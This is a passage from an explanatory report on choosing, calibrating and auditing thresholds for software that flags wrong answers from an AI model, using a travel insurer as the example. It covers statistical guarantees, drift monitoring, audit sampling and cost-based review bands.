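| Flag scores of at least | F1 in sample A | F1 in sample B | F1 on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | **0.80** | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 | **0.65** |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.57 |
| 0.1 (everything) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

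Sample A leads to a threshold of 0.7, which flags 26 of the 100 answers and catches 60% of the wrong ones. Sample B leads to 0.3, which flags 68 and catches 93%. Neither sample leads to 0.5, the best threshold for the full set.

The threshold chosen on sample A also looks much better than it is, with an F1 of 0.80 on that sample and 0.64 on all 100 answers. The search keeps the threshold with the highest measured F1, and part of that F1 is usually luck. Choosing a threshold on the test set inflates F1 in the same way. Across 48 sets of Jev's scores, mean F1 was 0.811 with the threshold chosen on the test items and 0.761 with cross-validation, though some of this gap arises because cross-validation tunes on only half the labels.

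Using the same labels to choose the detector makes the problem worse. On each benchmark, Guo and colleagues tried 15 to 40 ways of questioning Jev and combining its answers. They picked the best one on half the items, then compared its F1 on the other half with the highest F1 any of them reached on that half. The highest F1 was typically 0.039 above that of the chosen method, and up to 0.176 above it. An insurer that compares many detectors on the same 100 answers therefore needs fresh answers to measure how well the chosen detector performs.

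Larger samples don't always prevent overfitting. On six of the 31 benchmarks, the cross-validated threshold gave a lower F1 than a threshold of 0.5. The largest loss, from 0.706 to 0.550, was on a privacy benchmark with 98 items, only 18 of them positive. But F1 also fell from 0.741 to 0.697 on a benchmark of confidently stated wrong answers, which had 298 items and 102 positives.

### How many answers to mark

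The number of wrong answers in the sample matters more for estimating recall than the sample's total size. With 25 wrong answers, a measured recall of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.08. The next table shows how many randomly chosen answers the specialist would have to mark to find 25 wrong ones.

| Error rate | Chance that ten answers include no wrong one | Answers to mark to find about 25 wrong ones |
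|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 83 |
| 10% | 35% | 250 |
| 2% | 82% | 1,250 |

At an error rate of 2%, most samples of ten contain no wrong answers, so they can't be used to tune the threshold for F1. Marking 1,250 answers at $2 each would cost the insurer $2,500.

The insurer could label fewer answers by choosing ones near the likely threshold instead of at random. *Detecting Statements in Text* (Chausson and Ross, 2024) does this for the related task of finding texts that make a particular claim, such as that sea levels are not rising. Its method, probabilistic bisection, starts by treating every threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A person then labels the text whose score is closest to the median of this distribution, and the software uses the label to update the distribution.

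Applied to risk scores, the method would begin with an answer that scores about 0.5. If that answer is correct, the threshold is probably higher, and the software might assign an 80% probability to thresholds above 0.5. This moves the median to 0.69, so the specialist would next mark an answer that scores about 0.69. The process can stop when, for example, 95% of the probability lies within a range 0.10 wide.

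This search tends to settle where about half the answers are wrong, because wrong answers move the threshold down and correct ones move it up by the same rule. That threshold suits a developer for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but the insurer should flag even answers with a 5% chance of being wrong. The marked answers are also not a random sample, so precision and recall measured on them don't represent the whole task.

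### A limit on false alarms from correct answers alone

When a model is usually right, correct answers are much easier to collect than wrong ones. Correct answers alone are enough to set a threshold that limits the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the insurer has a random sample of 100 correct travel answers and wants to flag at most 5% of correct answers. It accepts a 10% chance that the sample will lead to a higher rate. It sorts the 100 risk scores from lowest to highest, takes the 99th as the threshold, and flags only answers that score above it. A value at a given position in a sorted sample is called an order statistic.

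To see why the 99th score works, let q be the score that separates the riskiest 5% of all correct travel answers from the rest. The false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if the threshold is below q. The 99th score is below q only if at least 99 of the 100 sampled answers are. Each answer has a 95% chance of scoring below q, so the probability is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.037

The 98th score has an 11.8% probability of exceeding the 5% limit, more than the 10% the insurer allows, so the 99th is the lowest threshold that qualifies. The more obvious choice, the 95th score, would exceed the limit in about 62% of samples.

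With n correct answers, a target false-alarm rate τ and an allowed chance of failure δ, the general rule is to take the smallest k that satisfies:

P(at least k of n answers score below q) = Σ C(n, j) (1−τ)ʲ τⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed from j = k to n

The strictest threshold available is the highest score in the sample, where k = n. It fails with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.105 for 44 answers and 0.099 for 45. The insurer therefore needs at least 45 correct answers for any score in the sample to give the guarantee, whatever the detector. This minimum rises quickly for stricter targets.

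| Target false-alarm rate | Correct answers needed, 90% confidence | Correct answers needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

If 30% of answers are wrong, the specialist would have to mark about 64 to find 45 correct ones. Having more correct answers than the minimum allows a less cautious threshold. With 100 correct answers, the average false-alarm rate is about 2%, well below the 5% limit, so the detector misses some errors that it would catch with a rate closer to 5%.

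The guarantee does not cover recall. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* when they used this procedure, which they credit to an earlier method called FactTest. They compared two detectors of wrong mathematical proofs. The simpler one asks a model 16 times whether the whole proof is wrong and counts the votes. The other, OSVerify, first looks for possible errors in each part of the proof and then checks each suspected error 16 times. Its risk score is the highest number of votes for any one error.

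They set the thresholds with 90% confidence on 100 correct solutions to Putnam mathematics competition problems, then tested them on solutions to other Putnam problems. The F1 figures below follow from their counts.

| Target false-alarm rate | Detector | False alarms | Wrong proofs caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Votes on the whole proof | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 | 0 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 | 0.86 |
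| 10% | Votes on the whole proof | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 | 0.45 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 | 0.87 |

At the 5% target, the threshold for votes on the whole proof was 16, the highest possible score. No proof could score above it, so the detector flagged nothing and stayed within its false-alarm limit. When Nie and colleagues chose the threshold on the test proofs themselves, the same detector appeared to catch 38% of wrong proofs with at most 5% false alarms. Part of the difference arises because the guarantee is conservative.

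The test was also too small to confirm the 5% limit. Even if OSVerify's true false-alarm rate were 12%, a test on 50 correct proofs would produce two or fewer false alarms about one time in 20.

A limit on false alarms doesn't ensure good precision either, since precision also depends on the error rate.

The correct answers must also be typical of those the detector will see. If the insurer used only answers that customers had quickly confirmed, it might collect mostly answers to easy questions, which would have low risk scores. The threshold would then be too low, and the detector would flag too many correct answers to harder questions. Answers written by the insurer's own staff might also be atypical, because the assistant may phrase things differently. In the Putnam test, the correct proofs were official solutions and the wrong ones came from language models, so the results don't show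 how often OSVerify would flag a correct proof written by a model.

### Combining several scores

An insurer with several detectors may not know which one suits travel questions. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* combines the detectors' scores while limiting the overall false-alarm rate. It also needs only correct answers for calibration.

For each score, the method counts how many of the n correct answers look at least as risky as the new one. It then calculates a conformal p-value:

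p = (1 + number at least as risky) / (1 + n)

A low p-value means that few correct answers score as high. Flagging every answer with any p-value below 0.10 would cause too many false alarms, because each extra score is another chance to flag a correct answer. The method therefore uses stricter limits. With two scores and a target of 10%, it flags an answer if the smaller p-value is at most 0.033 or if both are at most 0.067.

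Suppose the insurer has 99 correct answers. Four of them have an entropy at least as high as a new answer's, and five have at least as much contradiction between samples. The p-values are 5/100 and 6/100. Neither alone is low enough to flag the answer, but both are below 0.067, so the software flags it. The full method makes these limits somewhat stricter to allow for chance in the calibration sample. This adjustment can be smaller when the sample is larger. The tests used 1,000 correct examples by default.

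In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the method had a recall between 72% and 90% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. This was between 0.01 and 5.6 percentage points higher than the recall of the best single score. The gain is modest, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which single score would be best.

These tests flagged questions rather than individual answers. The researchers generated 20 answers per question and usually counted a question as safe if at least 18 of them resembled the reference answer. The false-alarm limit therefore applies to questions that the model answers correctly almost every time. An insurer that wants to limit false alarms among all correct answers would have to calibrate on individual answers.

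### A limit on the errors that get through

The insurer may care less about false alarms than about what share of the answers shown to customers without a warning are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method that limits this share. The method needs both correct and wrong answers from the task.

For each possible threshold, the method counts the wrong answers among those left unflagged and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true share of unflagged answers that are wrong. It then chooses the threshold that leaves the most answers unflagged while keeping this bound within the target. For example, if 4 of 100 unflagged answers are wrong, the observed share is 4% but the 95% upper bound is 8.9%, so the threshold would meet a 10% target but not a 5% one. Even if none were wrong, the insurer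 would need 59 unflagged answers to meet a 5% target at this confidence level.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. In their proof, Dong and Shinnou account for this by fixing the list of thresholds in advance and dividing the allowed chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the upper bound in the example rises from 8.9% to 12.9%, so the threshold no longer meets the 10% target.

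Their printed algorithm skips this correction and tries every score in the calibration data. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But the algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes, so their proof doesn't cover the algorithm as written.

The method still worked well in most tests. They used entropy over meanings to score answers from seven models and randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times. On trivia questions with a 10% target error rate, the actual rate among unflagged answers averaged between 8.6% and 9.2%, depending on the model. The share of answers left unflagged ranged from 52% to nearly 100%.

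The method sometimes found no threshold that met the target. With Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of a set of common-sense questions wrong, it found none for a 5% target in any of the 100 splits. With Vicuna-13B, it found one in 14 splits, but the error rate among unflagged test answers in those splits averaged 5.5%. A threshold is more likely to pass when the calibration half happens to contain few confident errors, and the test half may contain more. Finding no threshold counts as a success under the guarantee, so the share of returned thresholds that meet the target can be lower than 90% or 95%.

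### When the task changes

All these guarantees assume that the calibration answers and the later ones come from the same source. If only the error rate changes, the limits on false alarms still hold, as they do for a borrowed threshold, but the limit on unflagged errors can fail. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, 2.7% of unflagged answers are wrong when the overall error rate is 10%, and 20% are wrong when it is 50%.

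A limit on false alarms fails if correct answers start to score higher. In the invented set of 100, a threshold of 0.9 flags 3% of the correct answers. If the insurer added a product with more complicated rules and every correct answer scored 0.2 higher, the same threshold would flag 11% of them.

Pooling tasks doesn't remove the problem. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* also calibrated on 3,000 correct examples from two question sets combined. Performance on each set changed by less than 0.3 percentage points, but the paper doesn't report how the false-alarm rate changed. A false-alarm limit set on pooled answers applies to the mixture, not necessarily to each task. If the insurer pooled equal numbers of correct car and travel answers, an overall rate of 5% could mean 1% on car questions and 9% on travel questions.

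## Checking the threshold once the detector is in use

A threshold can stop working without any visible fault, because the software keeps flagging some answers and passing others. There is little evidence on how well developers notice this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring after release. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it and only nine tested it in live use.

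### What unlabelled answers can show

The travel insurer can track the share of answers it flags, the distribution of scores and the mix of question types without marking any answers. If the software normally flags 8% of answers, chance alone typically moves that share by about 0.9 percentage points in a week with 1,000 answers, so a week at 12% is a sign that something has changed. Scores can also shift without changing the share flagged. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and many scores rise from 0.1 to 0.4, the change shows up only in the distribution.

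Detecting a change in the mix of question types requires a separate count of each type. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as news topics. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 that included a change. The best monitors of risk scores or input text detected 97% to 100% of switches to a new kind of task, within 2 to 13 items on average. They missed almost every change in the mix of news topics, because each article still looked ordinary. A test that counted the predicted topics detected 95% to 99% of those changes, after about 36 articles.

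That test also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of streams where nothing had changed, and the new mix of topics did not lower the models' accuracy. An alarm is therefore only a reason to check some answers by hand.

Precision can fall even when the share of answers flagged stays steady. Suppose that in March the assistant gave 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and the detector flagged 170 answers, 80 of them wrong. In April a new model gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000, and the detector catches 40 of them. But the new model's correct answers are longer and more of them look risky, so false alarms rise from 90 to 130. The detector still flags 170 answers and catches 80% of errors, but its precision has fallen from 47% to 24%.

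Sometimes none of the figures computed without labels change. For example, the insurer may change its terms while the assistant keeps giving the old answers with the same scores.

The share flagged is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared the two for five detectors that check whether a document supports a claim, all with a threshold of 0.5. On two sets of dialogue summaries, three detectors flagged too few claims and two flagged too many. The researchers then tuned one detector's threshold on labelled outputs from one model so that the share flagged matched the error rate, and applied it to outputs from five other models. On answers to web search questions, this reduced the average gap between the share flagged and the error rate from 14.4 to 3.4 percentage points, although a detector can flag the right number of answers and still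 flag the wrong ones. Tuning the threshold instead to separate supported from unsupported claims as well as possible widened the gap to 20.2 points.

### Changes that make an old threshold wrong

A new model version is the most obvious reason to check a threshold, but the developer may not know that the version has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an interface. All nine had dated or versioned model names, but only five documented names that stay fixed to one version. Other names are aliases that move to newer models. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. Even under a fixed name, a provider can change the hidden instructions or safety filters around the model.

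Developers can look for such changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that compares a model's token probabilities over time and can detect a change as small as one step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities.

Another check is to rerun a fixed set of questions after every update. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of requests for which the software's decision changes. Suppose the insurer reruns 500 stored questions, and 30 answers gain a flag while 30 others lose theirs. The share flagged is the same, but 12% of decisions have changed. Sampled answers vary even without an update, so the insurer should also run the old version twice to see how many decisions change by chance. This check can't detect a correct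 answer that has become wrong without gaining a flag, so someone must also mark the answers as right or wrong.

The detector's own settings matter as much as the model. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, and "no" otherwise. At a temperature of 1.5, the probability of "yes" falls to 81%, and at 0.5 it rises to 99%. If the software flags every answer on which five samples don't all agree, it will flag this question 41% of the time at a temperature of 1, 65% at 1.5 and 6% at 0.5. Taking ten samples instead of five at a temperature of 1 would also raise the flagging rate to 65%, so, as with cuts on entropy, a threshold applies only to the number of samples it was chosen for.

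New kinds of question can lead to errors that the detector scores as safe. Saeed and colleagues had their software switch to a stricter threshold after an alarm. When the incoming questions changed to exam questions from many subjects, the switch reduced the share of question streams that exceeded a 10% error target from 98% to 44% for a small model, but only from 100% to 84% for a larger one. The models gave many wrong answers with high confidence, so those answers still passed the stricter threshold.

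### Chat history, typos and prompt wording

Bakman and colleagues tested how well 19 detectors perform when the input changes in ways that don't affect the right answer. They used 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 maths problems, with the same two models as in their threshold tests. In one test they put three earlier questions and answers before each new question. In another they added typos by changing one or two characters. In a third they told the model to be confident and avoid hesitation, or used a similar prompt found by an automated search.

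Earlier conversation did little harm to most detectors, with the attention score as the main exception. Such conversation sometimes helped, as when GPT-4o-mini saw similar maths problems first. Typos also did little harm to most detectors. The instruction to be confident did more harm, especially to scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores that compare sampled answers were less affected.

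The researchers reported these results as prediction rejection ratios, which measure how quickly accuracy improves as the software rejects the riskiest answers. The ratio is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a fixed threshold still works. A developer who edits the prompt should therefore recheck the threshold, even if the detector has ranked answers well under different prompts.

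### Auditing flagged and unflagged answers

To measure precision and recall once the detector is in use, the insurer needs a random sample of flagged answers and another of unflagged ones. Suppose the assistant has given 10,000 answers, and the claims specialist checks 100 of the flagged answers and 200 of the unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 9,200 |
| Answers audited | 100 | 200 |
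| Wrong answers found | 40 | 4 |
| Estimated wrong answers in total | 320 | 184 |

Precision is about 40%, since 40 of the 100 audited flags are wrong answers. Recall is the estimated number of wrong answers caught divided by the estimated number overall, 320/(320 + 184), or about 63%. The error rate is about 5%.

The recall estimate is much less certain than it looks. Finding four wrong answers in a sample of 200 unflagged answers is consistent with a true error rate between 0.55% and 5.04%, at 95% confidence. Across all 9,200 unflagged answers, that means between about 50 and 464 missed errors. Even if the count of 320 caught errors were exact, recall could be from about 41% to 86%.

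Precision is uncertain too, ranging from about 30% to 50%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) shows how to combine the two audits into a guaranteed lower bound on recall. The developer uses a low estimate of the errors caught and a high estimate of the errors missed. Here those are 243 and 464, which gives 243/(243 + 464), so the insurer can be 95% confident only that recall is at least 34%.

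The same paper proves that labels on flagged answers alone can't bound the number of misses. Without the second audit, the 9,200 unflagged answers could all be correct or all be wrong, so recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. This matters because many firms check only what their software flags.

### Why recall costs more to measure

Each wrong answer in the unflagged sample stands for 46 answers, because the specialist marked 200 of 9,200. If she had found five wrong answers instead of four, estimated recall would have dropped from 63% to 58%. Each flagged answer in the audit stands for only eight.

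Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied this problem for software that removes harmful posts. They aimed to estimate the share of violations among the posts it leaves up to within a fifth of that share's value. For a share of 2%, this takes about 4,700 labels from a very large pool, or about 3,100 from the insurer's 9,200 answers, which would cost about $6,200 at $2 each. For a share of 40%, such as the insurer's precision, about 140 labels are enough. If the specialist already checks every flagged answer, measuring precision costs nothing extra.

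Sampling more heavily near the threshold can reduce the number of labels needed, since misses tend to be more common there. Suppose 1,200 of the unflagged answers score just below the threshold and 10% of them are wrong, while 0.8% of the other 8,000 are wrong, for a total of 184 misses. The next table shows the typical error in the estimate of that total for different ways of dividing 200 labels between the two groups.

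| Labels near the threshold | Labels further below | Typical error, in answers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (their share of the pool) | 174 | 89 |
| 67 | 133 | 76 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 150 | 50 | 105 |

The best split gives answers near the threshold more than twice their proportional share of the labels. Giving them even more makes the estimate worse, because each of the few labels left for the large group then represents too many answers. The best split needs about 30% fewer labels than a plain random sample for the same accuracy. In tests on toxic comments, Wei and colleagues cut the number of labels by up to half. They recommend forming groups of equal size by score, labelling a few items in each, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels among the groups.

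The insurer must then weight each group by its size. If the specialist finds seven wrong answers among the 67 near the threshold and one among the other 133, the estimate is 7/67 × 1,200 + 1/133 × 8,000, or about 186 misses. Treating the 200 labels as one random sample would give 368. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the scores used for grouping don't have to be accurate. Random sampling within each group and correct weighting keep the estimate valid, and poor scores only make it less precise.

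### Mistakes in the audit

The calculations assume that the specialist is always right. If she wrongly marked 1% of correct answers as wrong, she would add about 90 false misses to the unflagged pool, and recall would appear to be 54% instead of 63%. Rechecking every "wrong" verdict in the unflagged sample takes little time because there are so few.

Disagreement between ratings can be common. In an audit of a recommendation system, *Dear Algo* (2026) reports that three ratings were unanimous for only 118 of 300 items. It also helps to hide the score from the person marking, as *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) did in an audit of face-recognition data.

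Another language model can mark many more answers than the specialist can. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model. In a test where questions became harder partway through, this raised an alarm sooner and kept false alarms below the 15% target. But the judging model can also change without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly giving the judge a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. If its scores for those answers change, the judge has changed, whether or not the assistant has.

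### Two thresholds with a review band

With two thresholds, the software can show safe answers, withhold very risky ones and send those in between to a person.

The costs determine where the thresholds go. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, w the cost of showing a wrong answer, c the cost of a check, and g the cost of withholding a correct answer. For simplicity, suppose that withholding a wrong answer costs nothing and that the person checking makes no mistakes. Showing the answer then costs pw on average, checking it costs c, and withholding it costs (1−p)g. A check is the cheapest option when:

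c/w < p < 1 − c/g

If a check costs the insurer $2, a wrong answer $40, and withholding a correct answer $10, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.80. On the invented set of 100 answers, this policy costs $196, compared with $200 for checking everything, so the upper threshold hardly helps. If a check cost $6, the band would narrow to between 0.15 and 0.40, and the benefit would be larger.

| Policy when a check costs $6 | Answers checked | Cost per 100 answers |
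|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 | $600 |
| Show or check | 68 | $488 |
| Show or withhold | 0 | $440 |
| Show, check or withhold | 42 | $412 |

Above $8 a check, the band disappears and the insurer should only show or withhold answers.

A middle band of scores can also mark cases where the detector has too little evidence to decide. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes software that warns when an AI agent drifts from its intended behaviour. Low scores indicate drift, while scores between −0.032 and 0.05 count as neutral and don't trigger a warning by themselves. The software asks users to label alerts near the boundary first. Its thresholds were set on 100 artificial prompts, so they would need checking on real ones.

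### When to separate the thresholds

Separate thresholds are easiest to set by answer format, as Xu and colleagues did. The developer could also build the format into the score. Saeed and colleagues compared two scores in 27 tests of a small model, using one threshold per score for all tasks. The first score was the probability of the chosen option, and the error rate among accepted answers exceeded a 10% target in 15 tests. The second score also took account of the number of options and the gap between the top two, and the error rate exceeded the target in five tests. For a larger model, it exceeded the target in five tests with the first score and three with the second.

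A difference in precision between two types of question is not enough reason to give them separate thresholds. Suppose the insurer's 100 audited flags include 50 on yes/no questions, where 12 answers are wrong, and 50 on open questions, where 28 are wrong. Precision is 24% for yes/no questions and 56% for open ones, a gap too large to be chance. But the model may make fewer errors on yes/no questions, in which case the same threshold could still be right for both.

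The better test is to check whether answers that score close to the threshold are correct. If the insurer should flag any answer with at least a 5% chance of being wrong, about 5% of the answers at the threshold should be wrong for every type of question. If the error rate there is 1% for yes/no questions and 15% for open ones, the insurer should raise the threshold for yes/no questions and lower it for open ones, assuming that higher scores mean a higher risk of error. Measuring such low error rates takes hundreds of labelled answers for each type, so it makes sense to start with the types that customers ask about most.

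Setting a separate threshold for each task doesn't always work, even with labels. Saeed and colleagues did further training on three new tasks, then set a threshold for each task on 160 labelled items, again with a 10% error target. On customer requests that included many outside the assistant's scope, the old thresholds had rejected every answer. With the new thresholds, the two models answered 44.5% and 67% of requests, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. On financial news, the models answered only 1.2% and 7.3% of items and got 40% and 27% of those wrong. On banking questions, no threshold met the target, and the models answered nothing.

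### What to report

Precision and recall should be reported separately. Wei and colleagues point out that a combined score such as F1 hides whether a detector flags too much or too little. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be even more misleading. In the audit above, the insurer's detector makes the right decision on about 93% of answers, but flagging nothing would be right on 95%.

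A report for the insurer could look like this, with an invented threshold and settings.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | flag risk scores of 0.6 or more |
| How the developer chose it | highest F1 on 300 labelled travel answers |
| Settings | model version, prompt, five samples, temperature 1 |
| Audit | 100 of 800 flagged and 200 of 9,200 unflagged answers, chosen at random |
| Error rate | about 5% (roughly 3% to 7%) |
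| Share flagged | 8% |
| Precision | about 40% (30% to 50%) |
| Recall | about 63% (at least 34%, with 95% confidence) |
| F1 | 0.49 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.10 |

The report should include the settings because changing any of them is a reason to repeat the audit. If the insurer uses a separate threshold for each type of question, it should give these figures and the number of answers audited for each type.
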